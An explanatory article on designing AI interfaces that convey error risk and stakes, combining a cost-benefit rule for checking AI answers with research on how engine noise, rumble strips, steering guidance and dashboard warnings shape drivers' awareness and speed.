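# Designing AI interfaces that keep users aware of error risk and stakes

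## Error risk, stakes and the decision to check

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions on almost any subject. Suppose a parent asks an assistant what to cook with chicken thighs and a tin of chickpeas, and an hour later asks how many millilitres of a liquid painkiller to give a feverish toddler. Both answers come back as a few friendly, orderly sentences, and either could be wrong. A bad dinner suggestion leads to a dull meal, but a bad dose can put the child in hospital. Because the two answers look alike, the parent has to recognise the difference in stakes some other way.

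That difference has two parts, which everyday talk about "risky" AI tends to conflate. *Error risk* is the chance that a given AI answer or action is wrong. *Stakes* are how much harm follows if the error goes through, including whether anyone can undo it. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act covers both with the word "risk", which it defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. That suits a law that has to sort whole products into classes, but a person looking at a single answer needs to consider the two separately.

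Error risk and stakes vary independently. A chatbot may well misname a minor character in an old film, but the mistake hurts nobody. A dose copied from a standard table is very probably right, but the rare error matters a great deal. Stakes can also differ when the answer is the same. A nursing student revising for an exam and a parent giving a child medicine might type the same question and get the same reply, with the same chance of error.

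AI assistants increasingly take actions as well as answer questions, so their errors can cause more kinds of harm. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a paper on how often an AI agent should pause for its user's confirmation, gives examples: a fee for changing a wrongly booked flight, an email sent to the wrong person, and a permanently deleted file. The user can correct the booking by paying the fee, but can't recover the file.

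Chatbot users are more likely to want to know when a chatbot is unsure if the stakes are high. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Asked when it would be important to know that a chatbot was not confident, 79% chose health and medical advice, while 59% chose everyday needs such as recipes and trip planning. Only 14 of the 1,000 said they always verified what a chatbot told them, and 39 said they never did. When giving reasons for double-checking, 38.9% named an important or high-stakes subject. These are self-reports, and people may check less often than they say.

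### The checking rule

Checking costs something. The parent can read the leaflet in the box or ring a pharmacist, and the cook can look up a second recipe, but each of these takes time and attention. A short rule gives the point at which the effort is worth it. A check pays when

**p × L × d > c**

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* is the loss if the error goes through, *d* is the chance that the check catches the error, and *c* is the cost of checking. The left-hand side is the loss that the check prevents on average. Here is the rule applied to the two answers, with invented figures:

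| | Dinner suggestion | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error, *p* | 2% | 2% |
| Loss if it goes through, *L* | $5 | $20,000 |
| Chance that the check catches it, *d* | 80% | 80% |
| Cost of checking, *c* | $2 | $20 |
| Worth of the check, *p × L × d* | $0.08 | $320 |
| Does the check pay? | No | Yes |

A rough estimate of the loss is enough to apply the rule. Putting a price on a child's illness is crude, but the gap here is so wide that any reasonable price would give the same result.

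Even if the interface showed an accurate "98% confident" under both answers, a sensible user would start cooking after the first but phone to check the dose after the second. A user who knows only the confidence figure therefore cannot tell whether to check. By the same rule, checking the dinner answer would be worthwhile only if the assistant were wrong more than half the time, while checking the dose would be worthwhile until the error rate fell to about one in 800.

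A check can be worth its cost and still leave substantial risk. In the drug example, the check misses one error in five, which leaves an average loss of $80. A second check, equally good and independent of the first, would be worth about $65, well above its $20 cost, but a third would be worth only about $13. Independence matters because asking the same assistant "are you sure?" may simply reproduce the original mistake. A careless check can also lead a user to abandon a right answer, a harm that the rule omits and should count as a cost.

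Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out a fuller version for people who hand tasks to an AI at work. They call the net value of checking the "verification surplus". In their notation it is

(1 − *p*ₐ) × [(*b* + *ℓ*) × *p*ᵥᵥ − *C*ᵥᵥ] × *φ*(*s*) − *C*ᵥ(*s*)

The chance that the AI is right is *p*ₐ, so the first term is the chance of error. The worker gains *b* from success and loses *ℓ* from failure, so the amount at stake is *b* + *ℓ*. The function *φ*(*s*) is the chance that checking with effort *s* finds the error, and *C*ᵥ(*s*) is the cost of that effort. In the model, *φ* rises quickly at first and then flattens, because the easy errors are found early.

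The part in square brackets is new. A worker who finds an error still has to redo the task, at a cost *C*ᵥᵥ, and succeeds only with probability *p*ᵥᵥ. Suppose the parent finds that the dose is wrong, needs another $30 of effort to get the right one, and succeeds 95% of the time. The check is then worth about $304 instead of $320, so the decision to check stays the same. If the cook needs $4 of effort to find a better dinner, with the same success rate, that check is worth about one cent instead of eight.

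The size of the loss *L* in their model also depends on whose loss is counted. In their illustrative figures, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. A worker who weighs only the 14 may skip a check that the employer would want, without being lazy or biased. The same gap exists outside work when a parent asks an AI about medicine for a toddler, because the toddler bears the physical harm if the answer is wrong.

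American negligence law has a similar rule. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit had to decide whether the attendant's absence put the barge's owner at fault. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable when B is less than P times L.

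Hand's formula has no term for whether the precaution would have worked, but his opinion considers this. Hand reasoned that nobody would have listened to the attendant about the mooring lines, so his absence did not reduce the owner's claim for the collision damage. But an attendant would have found the leak and called the nearby tugs, whose pumps could have kept the barge afloat, so the owner had to bear a share of the loss from the sinking. In the terms of the checking rule, the attendant's *d* was close to zero for the mooring failure and high for the leak.

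### How people decide in practice

There is evidence that people behave roughly as if they weighed these factors, though nobody does the arithmetic while using a chatbot. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had 731 people look for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In a study with 114 participants, a larger payment for correct answers led people to accept fewer wrong ones, as the rule predicts. Explanations that took less effort to check had the same effect in other studies, which also fits the rule.

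Those participants had a clear reward, but chatbot users mostly have to guess *p* and *L* from cues. A *cue* is anything a person perceives that carries information about error risk or stakes, whether or not anyone designed it. A pharmacist who hesitates and goes to look something up gives the customer a cue about error risk. The thickness of a mortgage contract and the request to sign every page are cues about stakes. With a language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, some of the familiar cues are missing or misleading. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that such models often state invented facts in the same fluent, confident language as true ones.

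Users can err by accepting an AI output that is wrong (*overreliance*) or by rejecting or needlessly redoing one that is right (*underreliance*). Both terms describe behavior, as Ibrahim and colleagues stress, which is separate from trust. An employee with a deadline in ten minutes may have little trust in an assistant's summary and still paste it into a report, which is overreliance if the summary is wrong.

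The checking rule conflicts slightly with these definitions. In the invented figures, one dinner suggestion in fifty is bad, and a cook who never checks will accept it. Each of those acceptances counts as overreliance, even though the cook is right not to check. An interface that eliminated overreliance would waste a lot of people's time on checking low-stakes suggestions. The number of wrong answers people accept is therefore a poor measure of an interface unless it is considered alongside how much each error mattered and how much time the extra checking took.

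The definitions are also hard to apply to language models, because their answers are often partly right. An assistant may give the correct dose but the wrong interval between doses. A parent who follows the dose and checks the interval has relied on the assistant well, but a simple tally of accepted and rejected answers can't record that. Ibrahim and colleagues propose asking instead whether the outcome met the person's needs.

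*Situation awareness*, a term from the study of pilots, drivers and control-room staff, means knowing what is happening around you, what it means and what is likely to come next. The definition goes back to Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) applies it to people who work with AI. A driver with good situation awareness sees brake lights ahead, understands that the traffic is bunching up, and expects to have to stop. A parent with good situation awareness would notice that the answer assumes a particular strength of syrup, understand that the bottle in the cupboard may be a different strength, and foresee a double dose.

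*Oversight* means a person checking, correcting or stopping what an AI system does. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) limit the word to deliberate activity by people whom an organisation has assigned and trained to monitor a system and intervene. Their definition covers a radiologist who corrects an AI's report on a scan, but not a parent who checks an AI's answer at home. In both cases, though, we can apply their test that oversight works if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also warn that bad arrangements can leave people responsible for preventing harm without any real power to do so.

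For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, *Article 14* calls for interface tools that let people oversee the system effectively and override or stop it, and that help them stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. The amount of oversight required depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. For remote biometric identification, which identifies people by features such as their faces, the article generally forbids acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though it allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. This rule makes the second check from the drug example a legal requirement in a case where a mistake harms someone other than the user.

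### Why drivers are a useful comparison

Much of the best evidence on what happens when cues disappear comes from cars. Drivers cannot see how hard a crash would be or how much grip the tyres have left, just as chatbot users cannot see the chance that an answer is wrong. Drivers judge these things partly from engine noise, vibration and the feel of the steering. *Vehicle Feedback and Driver Situation Awareness* (Walker, Stanton and Salmon, 2018) describes how car makers have spent decades removing these cues, usually for comfort and refinement and increasingly because of automation. The loss can be hard for drivers to notice. In simulator experiments reported in *The ironies of vehicle feedback in car design* (Walker, Stanton and Young, 2006), drivers showed little awareness that their own situation awareness had dropped.

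The comparison is imperfect because engines naturally get louder with speed, whereas the polish of a chatbot's prose was never a reliable sign of its truth. A designer who wants to put cues back into an AI interface may have to create new ones and make sure they are accurate.

Designers have mostly tried three ways to keep users aware of error risk and stakes. A *confidence display* is a number, colour, phrase or mark that shows how likely the AI's output is to be right, which gives the user information about *p*. *Deliberate friction* is a step, delay or question added to make the user think before relying on an output, such as asking for the user's own answer before showing the AI's. A *stake signal* shows how serious an error would be, for instance with a notice that a payment is final once it leaves the account. Of the three, only the stake signal gives the user information about *L*.

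## How noise and feel tell drivers about speed and danger

Speed raises both the chance of a crash and the harm it does. A faster driver has less time to react, and a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car has 78% more at 40 mph than at 30. The speedometer shows the exact speed, but drivers can't watch it all the time, so they also judge their speed by the view ahead, the noise in the cabin and the movements of the seat and steering wheel.

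### How sound combines with sight

Most of the noise inside a car comes from the engine, the tyres rolling on the road and the air rushing past. The engine's pitch depends on how fast it turns, which follows road speed as long as the driver stays in one gear, as Denjean, Roussarie and colleagues explain in *Influence du retour sonore dans l’habitacle automobile sur la perception de mouvement*, a French simulator study. A typical four-cylinder engine turning 3,000 times a minute fires 100 times a second. If the driver goes 10% faster in the same gear, it fires 110 times a second, and the pitch rises by more than a semitone and a half, which is easy to hear.

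Tyre and wind noise get louder as a car goes faster, whatever gear it is in. The mix of pitches is much the same in every car, but the loudness at a given speed varies a lot between models, so a driver in an unfamiliar car has to relearn how loud each speed sounds.

Sight contributes more than hearing. Hedges, signs and road markings stream past a moving car, and the faster the car goes, the faster this "optic flow" becomes. A common way to describe how people blend two such cues is a weighted average:

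**judged speed = w × (speed by eye) + (1 − w) × (speed by ear)**

The steadier cue gets the larger weight. If judgements by eye and by ear have independent errors with standard deviations *σ*ᵥ and *σ*ₕ, the weight on sight that gives the smallest error is *w* = *σ*ₕ² / (*σ*ᵥ² + *σ*ₕ²). With invented standard deviations of 6 mph for sight and 12 mph for hearing, sight gets a weight of 0.8, and the blended judgement has a standard deviation of about 5.4 mph, slightly less than sight alone. If the same driver moves to a quieter car, in which 60 mph sounds like 50, the blended judgement at 60 mph drops to 58, and a driver who wants to do 60 will speed up until it feels like 60.

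Less noise could therefore make drivers hold their speed less steadily, because they would have one less cue to how fast they are going. If a quieter car also feels slower, they would drive too fast.

### Experiments with less noise

Horswill and Plooy (2008) tested whether a car seems slower when it is quieter, using seven people and pairs of video clips filmed from a moving car. According to Denjean and colleagues, the first clip showed a car at 60 km/h with the cabin noise at its real level. The second showed a speed between 48 and 72 km/h, with the noise either at its real level or 5 decibels lower, and participants said whether it looked faster or slower than the first. All seven tended to judge the car as slower when the noise was reduced. A cut of 5 decibels removes about two-thirds of the sound's power but is a modest change to the ear, well within what better insulation could achieve.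 However, the participants were watching a screen, not driving.

In Merat and Jamson's *A Driving Simulator Study to Examine the Role of Vehicle Acoustics* (2011), twelve drivers aged 19 to 30 drove on an empty motorway in the University of Leeds simulator. They accelerated to 30 mph and held it for two minutes, did the same at 70, and then slowed to 30 again. Everyone first drove this course with a speedometer and normal sound. They then drove it twice without a speedometer, once with sound and once in silence, with half starting in silence.

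The drivers' speed varied more in silence than in either of the other drives, especially at 70 mph. They also tended to exceed their target speed, but the evidence for this is weaker because the result was only just statistically significant and the errors at 70 mph varied widely between drivers.

Denjean and colleagues separated engine noise from the other sounds of driving. Their 24 drivers, 22 of them men, accelerated to 70 or 90 km/h with the speedometer covered and then tried to hold that speed. They heard the full sound of a petrol or diesel car, only the tyres and wind, as in an electric car, or nothing. In silence, they overshot the target speed by about twice as much as with sound. They overshot slightly less with tyres and wind alone than with the engine running, which surprised the researchers. But they held their speed most steadily when they could hear the engine. Since the engine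 added little to the total volume, the researchers credit its changing pitch, which makes a small drift in speed easy to notice.

These drivers had trained with the engine sound on until they could come within 5 km/h of each target speed five times in a row. The silent condition was therefore also the least familiar, and unfamiliarity may explain part of the overshoot.

In Toronto, Ramkhalawansingh, Keshavarz and colleagues (2016) found a larger gain in steadiness. For *Age Differences in Visual-Auditory Self-Motion Perception during a Simulated Driving Task*, they asked people to hold 80 km/h on a winding country road with the speedometer covered. One group heard engine, tyre and wind noise, and another drove in silence. Among the 36 people whose data the researchers used, the standard deviation of speed was 9.4 km/h in silence and 5.1 km/h with sound. Nearly all of this gain came from drivers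 over 65. Sound had no reliable overall effect on average speed. It also made no difference to how well people kept to their lane, which suggests that it helped them sense speed rather than just keeping them more alert.

The older groups were not well matched in age, though. Of the 32 older recruits, 14 dropped out because of simulator sickness, and those left in the silent group averaged 74.5 years, compared with 66.8 in the other group. Within the silent group, the oldest drivers also had the most variable speeds, so age may account for part of the difference.

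### Choosing a speed with the speedometer in view

In most of these experiments, someone else set the target speed, but on a real road drivers choose their own. Their choice depends on what feels safe as well as on how fast they think they are going. Horswill and McKenna (1999), in *The development, validation, and application of a video-based technique*, measured this choice with film shot from a moving car. The speeds people preferred on film were related to their record of speed-related accidents, so the measure had some connection with real driving. Horswill and McKenna then varied the cabin noise and found that people preferred lower speeds when it was louder.

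The most striking numbers come from Hellier, Naweed and colleagues (2011), in *The influence of auditory feedback on speed choice, violations and comfort*. Forty-eight licensed drivers played a computer driving game, projected on a wall and controlled with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers told them to drive as they would in reality and to obey the traffic laws. Each person drove at one of four levels of engine noise:

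| Engine noise | Average speed |
|---|---|
| None | 68.5 mph |
| 65 dB | 59.8 mph |
| 75 dB | 41.5 mph |
| 85 dB | 41.1 mph |

The silent group also rated its drive the least comfortable, although car makers usually justify insulation by comfort.

A gap of 27 mph is hard to believe as an estimate of what happens on the road, and the second experiment in the same paper found a much smaller one. In that experiment, 24 people each drove at all four noise levels, so each driver's results could be compared across levels. They averaged 70.9 mph in silence and 65.2 mph at 80 decibels, a gap of under 6 mph. Their score for leaving the road or hitting things was 18.6 in silence and 10.4 at 80 decibels. The first experiment compared separate small groups, so chance differences between the people in each group could affect its results more. In the second experiment, men drove 25 mph faster than women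 on average, so a few extra men in one group could raise its mean a lot. However, the noise effect remained after Hellier and colleagues adjusted the first experiment's results for age and sex.

Both experiments used commercial games, in which a crash has no real consequences. Players in the second drove a racing-game course whose roads have a 50 mph limit, and they averaged well over that both in silence and at the noisiest setting. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size.

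The first game showed speed on both a dial and a digital readout, but the players still drove faster in silence. If silence only made people misjudge their speed, an accurate display should have prevented this. Hellier and colleagues conclude that the players probably knew how fast they were going, and that the noise had changed their sense of what speed was appropriate. Nobody tracked the players' eyes, so it's also possible that they rarely looked at the display. To support their conclusion, Hellier and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment on drivers who underestimated their speed when they slowed down after a long time driving fast. Projecting the speedometer into the drivers' line of sight did not reduce the error.

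In the Toronto experiment, by contrast, the silent and noisy groups did not differ significantly in average speed or steadiness during a practice drive with the speedometer visible. But those drivers had a target of 80 km/h and could use the speedometer to hold it. Hellier's players had to decide for themselves how fast was sensible, and a speedometer shows only their current speed. A speedometer can thus replace the felt cue when people already know what speed they want, but the feeling of speed still affects which speed they choose.

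### Vehicle feel and situation awareness

Engine noise is one of the cues that engineers call vehicle feedback, which also include vibration and the weight of the steering. Drivers are sensitive to this feedback. Walker and colleagues cite research from the 1950s in which most normal drivers could feel whether a medium-sized saloon had a heavy passenger in the back. In their own 2006 simulator study, they added and removed different kinds of non-visual feedback and measured situation awareness by asking drivers to recall what was going on around them. Awareness changed with the feedback, and sound affected it more than most other kinds did.

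Walker, Stanton and Young (2008), in *Feedback and driver situation awareness (SA)*, compared several ways of measuring awareness across three further experiments. Awareness generally tended to fall as feedback was reduced. This was evident from recall questions and from a method in which drivers talk aloud about what they notice but, as in the 2006 study, not from drivers' ratings of their own awareness. This may be because people judge their awareness by what they have noticed, and drivers have no record of what they missed.

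The same team looked for the effect on real roads in *What's happened to car design* (Walker, Stanton and Young, 2007). Among the ten participants, drivers of older cars, which give more feedback, had better situation awareness than drivers of modern ones. The sample was small, and old and new cars differ in far more than feel, so the result is useful mainly because it agrees with the simulator work, where the researchers could change only the feedback.

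Awareness is also only an indirect measure of crash risk. A driver who recalls less about the traffic may still brake in time, and none of these studies followed people long enough to find out whether such drivers crash more.

### Evidence that points the other way

Some early research found that noise had little or no effect on drivers' speed, and later papers disagree about the results. According to Hellier and colleagues, McLane and Wierwille's 1975 simulator study showed that drivers without engine noise exceeded their intended speed by about 3.2 km/h (2 mph). Merat and Jamson list the same study among those with no significant effect, as do Denjean and colleagues. Both accounts could be right if the difference was real but too small for the study to distinguish from chance. Evans (1970), by contrast, found that people with covered ears underestimated their speed.

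Later papers also disagree about what Horswill and McKenna's study found. Two say that noise had no effect on speed *estimates*, while Hellier and colleagues write that people with less noise were worse at estimating. The original abstract reports a clear effect on preferred speed and says further analyses pointed to perception as the likely cause. So the study isn't evidence that noise doesn't matter, though it supports the effect on preferred speed more strongly than the perceptual explanation.

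Horswill and Plooy attributed the mixed results to the task. People are bad at estimating their speed as a number, and the variation in their answers can hide a small effect. Comparing two clips is easier, which may be why the pair's experiment detected the effect with only seven people. This explanation is plausible, but it also implies that the effect is small compared with drivers' ordinary errors in judging speed.

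A more serious challenge comes from Horswill and Coster (2002), who observed drivers from the roadside and gave others a questionnaire about cars and driving. More cabin noise was associated with closer following and riskier decisions about pulling into gaps in traffic, but not with higher speed. Smoothness and handling had no effect on the risks people intended to take. If noise simply warned people of danger, drivers of noisy cars should have been more careful in all these ways. Later writers have cited the study as evidence that quiet makes people drive faster, a finding that does not appear in its summary.

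The noise findings concern what people said they would do, so they can't capture effects that drivers don't notice, such as a quiet car feeling slow. We can learn almost nothing from the simulator studies about following distance or gaps, because most of them used empty roads. Noise might make a driver slower but less patient, so a cue that improves one kind of decision may not improve others.

Horswill and Coster also found that people intended to take more risks in cars with higher performance and in cars with more safety features. The second result is an example of *risk compensation*, the tendency to take more risks when feeling safer. Faster cars encouraged risk-taking, and people who like risk also chose faster cars.

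An experiment by Bart Claus and Luk Warlop shows that the feeling of safety needn't come from the car's behaviour. IÉSEG's *Why driving a bigger car increases risk taking* describes how they told some people that a simulator was a small Toyota Yaris and others that it was a larger Toyota Avensis estate. The pedals and steering responded identically, but those who believed they had the bigger car drove more riskily. They apparently felt better protected, though they had no false impression of their speed.

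Quiet could work in the same way, which would fit the behaviour of Hellier's players, who could see their speed. If so, better information about speed would help a driver who underestimates 60 mph, but a driver who knows the speed and feels safe at it would need some reminder of what a crash would do.

### Speeding and crashes in electric cars

Electric cars remove engine noise but not tyre or wind noise, so they are a natural way to test how engine noise affects drivers. But a simple comparison with petrol cars can't isolate that effect, because electric cars also tend to accelerate quickly and weigh more, and different people buy them.

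In South Australia, Tesla and Audi had the most speeding offences per registered vehicle between July 2024 and June 2025. *Tesla drivers most likely to be caught speeding, police data shows* (The Driven, 2025) reports a rate of about one in six for drivers of Teslas, Audis and Rams, based on an analysis by the motoring club RAA. But RAA counted offences per vehicle, so a driver with three fines counts three times. RAA's *Car brands with the most speeding offences* gives 0.159 offences per vehicle for Ram and 0.105 for Toyota. Matt Vertudaches, RAA's senior traffic engineer, suggests that cars that are quiet at high speed can mask the driver's sense of speed. Quietness can't be the whole explanation, though, because Ram sells large petrol pickup trucks and most Audis also have combustion engines.

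In a survey of 1,000 British motorists, reported in EV Fleet World's *Almost half of EV drivers struggle to stay under speed limit*, 47.5% of electric-car drivers said they had trouble keeping to lower speeds, compared with 23% of all the motorists surveyed. The electric-car drivers blamed both the lack of engine noise and instant acceleration. The company behind the survey sells a device that alerts drivers on the road, so it had an interest in the result.

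Recordings of actual driving are more informative, but their results are less clear. MIT researchers recorded 24 drivers for a month each, covering about 38,000 miles in electric Tesla Model 3s and petrol Cadillac CT6s. The Tesla drivers sped for shorter periods than the Cadillac drivers on large main roads. But they were more likely to break the limit by a wide margin on residential streets and motorway-style roads, according to the conclusion quoted in The Autopian's *Having driver assistance tech in your car probably causes you to speed*. Noise could explain the residential result fairly well, because tyres and wind are quiet at low speed and an electric car has no engine noise. At motorway speeds there is plenty of other noise, so acceleration or the cars' different driver-assistance systems seem more likely causes.

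*Are electric vehicles riskier*, a University of Limerick study with the largest dataset, analysed recordings and insurance claims for 14,642 vehicles in the Netherlands. Electric cars had fewer speeding events than petrol and diesel cars, and less harsh braking, cornering and acceleration. But their drivers were more likely to make a claim for an at-fault accident, despite driving fewer miles.

The data can't rule out that careful people buy electric cars and would drive even more slowly in noisy ones. That could easily hide an effect of two or three miles an hour, but in 14,642 vehicles it could hardly hide one anywhere near the 27 mph of Hellier's first experiment. The extra claims also need an explanation other than speeding. The French result, in which drivers with only tyre and wind noise overshot slightly less than drivers with an engine, also suggests that losing engine noise has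 no such large effect. The total silence of the laboratory removes much more sound than an electric car does.

### Four properties of a good cue

Cabin noise helps drivers hold a steady speed without effort, even if its effect on speed is modest. It is a good cue because it is automatic, graded, continuous and physically tied to the hazard.

Noise reaches drivers automatically, whether or not they think to check their speed. A speedometer helps only drivers who look at it, which takes their eyes off the road for a moment. But people who never consciously used a cue may not notice when it is gone, as the self-ratings collected by Walker, Stanton and Young suggest.

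The noise is *graded*, meaning that it rises gradually with speed. A driver can therefore catch a drift of a few miles an hour before it becomes serious, whereas a warning light is only on or off, and somebody has to choose when it comes on. Drivers don't necessarily respond to graded noise in a graded way, though. In Hellier's first experiment, average speed fell by 18 mph as the noise rose from 65 to 75 decibels, then hardly changed as it got louder.

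A continuous cue lets drivers compare their current speed with their speed a moment earlier. If Horswill and Plooy are right, people do this better than they estimate an exact speed. Long exposure can dull the comparison, however, and drivers who leave a motorway after an hour often feel that they are going slower than they are.

The last property, that noise is *physically tied to the hazard*, is the hardest to imitate. The motion that makes a crash worse also makes the noise of the engine, tyres and air, so the driver can hear the danger without anyone having to estimate it first. A display in an automated car can only show what the car's computer has detected, and an AI's fluent prose has no physical tie to the hazard. Even noise is tied only loosely to danger, because it mainly reflects speed. A car doing 30 mph past a school is quieter than one doing 70 on an empty motorway but may well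 be more dangerous, so the driver still has to look at the road to judge how much the speed matters.

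## Warnings and uncertainty displays added to roads and cars

Road engineers and car makers also add cues on purpose. Engineers cut grooves into the road that rumble under a straying wheel. Car makers build steering that nudges the car back into its lane, and put warning lights, chimes and confidence bars on the dashboard. How well these make up for lost cues depends a lot on what triggers them. A groove makes noise when a tyre runs over it, whereas a dashboard warning appears only if the car's sensors and software have detected a problem.

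### Rumble strips

A rumble strip is a row of grooves or ridges along the edge or centre of a road. When a tyre rolls over it, the car vibrates and the cabin gets louder, which can rouse a drowsy or distracted driver in time to steer back. NCHRP's *Guidance for the Design and Application of Shoulder and Centerline Rumble Strips* (2009), from an American highway research programme, recommends strips that raise cabin noise by 10 to 15 decibels, or by 6 to 12 where cyclists use the road or people live nearby. An extra 10 decibels sounds about twice as loud. The recommendation is based on earlier research and common practice, because nobody had worked out how much noise it takes to alert an inattentive driver.

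NCHRP also estimated how much shoulder strips reduce crashes in which a single vehicle runs off the road, and how much centre-line strips reduce head-on crashes and sideswipes between vehicles going in opposite directions. These are the crashes the strips are meant to prevent. The brackets give the standard error in percentage points, and the true figure is probably within two standard errors of the estimate.

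| Road and position of strip | Reduction in target crashes | Reduction in target crashes that kill or injure |
|---|---|---|
| Rural freeway, shoulder | 11% (6) | 16% (8) |
| Rural two-lane road, shoulder | 15% (7) | 29% (9) |
| Rural two-lane road, centre line | 30% (5) | 44% (6) |
| Urban two-lane road, centre line | 40% (17) | 64% (27) |

The evidence is strongest for centre-line rumble strips on rural two-lane roads, where they probably reduce fatal and injury crashes by 32–56%. The urban figures are much less precise. *Longitudinal Rumble Strips and Stripes*, a fact sheet from the US Federal Highway Administration, gives a range of 44–64% for rural two-lane roads, but the 64% comes from NCHRP's urban estimate.

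Older studies of rumble strips found larger effects. According to a 2016 summary by the U.S. Department of Transportation, most state studies of freeways reported 30–40% fewer run-off-road crashes, and three states that counted only crashes caused by distracted or drowsy driving reported drops of 40–80%. Some of the difference may come from where agencies put the strips. If they choose stretches that have just had unusually many crashes for a few years, crashes there will probably fall anyway, and a simple before-and-after comparison will include that drop in the strips' measured effect. But a larger effect on drowsy and distracted drivers is to be expected, because the noise is meant to alert them.

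The strips do little to prevent other kinds of crashes. NCHRP does not expect them to help much when a tyre bursts, a driver swerves around an obstacle or someone has a heart attack at the wheel. Centre-line strips on rural two-lane roads cut total crashes by 9%. An entry in CMF Clearinghouse's *CMF / CRF Details*, a database of road-safety estimates, shows a 7% increase in total crashes for shoulder strips on one class of freeway, but the standard error is 3.9 points, so this could be chance.

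Rumble strips are still good value, because they are cheap and the crashes they prevent are often deadly. FHWA cites analyses in which the benefits were more than 100 times the cost. The National Academies' *Implementation of Federal Highway Administration Proven Safety Countermeasures* (2025) reports that strips on two-lane roads are among the safety measures that state transport departments most often use as standard practice.

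Like engine noise, a rumble strip's noise reaches drivers wherever they are looking and is physically tied to the hazard. But it doesn't vary with the degree of danger, and it gives no warning until the car has begun to leave its lane. An earlier warning seems to help, since NCHRP found that on rural freeways, strips close to the edge line prevented more deadly and injury crashes than strips farther out. Drivers also need almost no time to interpret the noise, because the right response is nearly always to steer back.

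Engineers also lay rumble strips across the lane to warn every driver of a junction or sharp bend. Sallam, El-Rayes and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the effectiveness and roadside noise of alternative transverse rumble strip designs*, cite studies in which strips before junctions slowed traffic by 1 to 5 mph and cut crash rates by 20–30%. These strips warn of a dangerous place rather than a driver's mistake, so they sound even for people who are driving well.

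### Steering guidance and faster driving

Some cars can inform the driver through the steering wheel. With *haptic steering guidance*, a motor gently turns the wheel towards the path the car's computer has calculated, while the driver keeps hold of the wheel and can overrule the motor. Drivers can feel where the lane is without looking away from the road. But the guidance also makes steering easier, and drivers may respond by going faster.

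In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (2016), Melman tested this at Delft University of Technology. Twenty-four people drove a simulated car down a winding lane lined with cones, with 20 centimetres of clearance on each side. Melman told them to drive as they normally would while hitting as few cones as possible. Each person drove the 13.9-kilometre course without steering guidance and with three versions of it, after a practice run with each.

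The continuous version predicted the car's position 0.7 seconds ahead and pushed the wheel harder the farther the car would be from the middle of the lane. With this guidance, people kept to their lane better but drove 7 km/h faster on average than without it. This is the same risk compensation seen with safety features in the previous section, and it offsets some of the guidance's safety benefit.

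Melman's other two versions improved lane-keeping without a significant rise in speed. One applied guidance only when the car's predicted position was more than 20 centimetres off centre, and stopped once it was within 10. The other guided continuously up to 125 km/h, then faded to half strength at 127.5 km/h and to nothing from 130 km/h. This second version also kept the reduction in workload that drivers reported with full continuous guidance.

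A narrow lane lined with cones is a severe test because the difficulty of steering limits drivers' speed. The guidance might affect speed less on an ordinary motorway, where staying in lane is easy. An earlier experiment by Mars and colleagues (2014) found no significant difference in speed between a group with guidance and a group without. Melman, whose drivers each tried every version, points out that comparing separate groups could miss a real difference.

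### Alerts and everyday driving habits

Data from ordinary roads suggest that the type of warning matters. In *General Behavioral Impact of Smart System Warnings*, Yang, Agarwal and Konana (2025) studied driving records that a large car maker collected from its vehicles' sensors. The records covered 195,743 vehicles sold in 2018 and 2019, according to *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire*, an article from Agarwal's business school, Texas McCombs. The researchers compared cars with and without warning systems, adjusting for differences in the vehicles and their drivers.

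A blind-spot warning alerts the driver to a vehicle alongside, just out of view. Cars with this feature had 6.76% fewer hard-braking events a day and 9.34% fewer speeding events. Lane-departure and forward-collision warnings require an immediate response, and cars with these had 5.65% more hard braking and 5.34% more speeding. Both patterns strengthened over time. With each extra month of use, drivers sped 0.40% less often with blind-spot warnings and 0.32% more often with the other two.

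Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much time a warning leaves for thought. A blind-spot warning lets drivers reflect on what they nearly missed, and they learn from it. An urgent warning triggers a reflex, so drivers learn little and come to rely on being warned. Agarwal suggests that a car could repeat the warning after a lane departure, when the driver has time to think about it.

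The sensor records can't show what drivers were thinking, and the extra hard braking may simply be a response to forward-collision warnings, which prompt people to brake hard. The extra speeding has no similar explanation, so it is better evidence of a change in habits. Buyers who choose different safety packages may also differ in ways the adjustments missed.

Even if the explanation is right, the urgent warnings do more good than harm. The technology magazine New Atlas reports that lane-departure and forward-collision warnings together cut collisions by 15%, and blind-spot warnings by 19%. Yang and colleagues estimate that the extra hard braking reduces the urgent warnings' safety benefit by 1.71%, and the extra speeding by 1.66%. A designer would still want to recover that loss.

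### From takeover requests to continuous displays

In all these cases, the driver controls the car. Some newer cars steer and control their own speed on suitable roads, but the driver has to take over when the automation reaches its limits. Until then, the driver doesn't feel the road through the steering and may be doing something else, so these cars usually issue a *takeover request*, a light and a sound that signal the driver to take control at once.

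A takeover request is either on or off. Until it comes on, drivers have no sign of a problem with the automation, and then they may have only a few seconds to look up, understand the traffic and act. A continuous uncertainty display is a graded cue, like engine noise, that shows how well the automation is working at every moment. If the system's confidence starts to fall, the driver can put down their phone and look at the road before there is an emergency.

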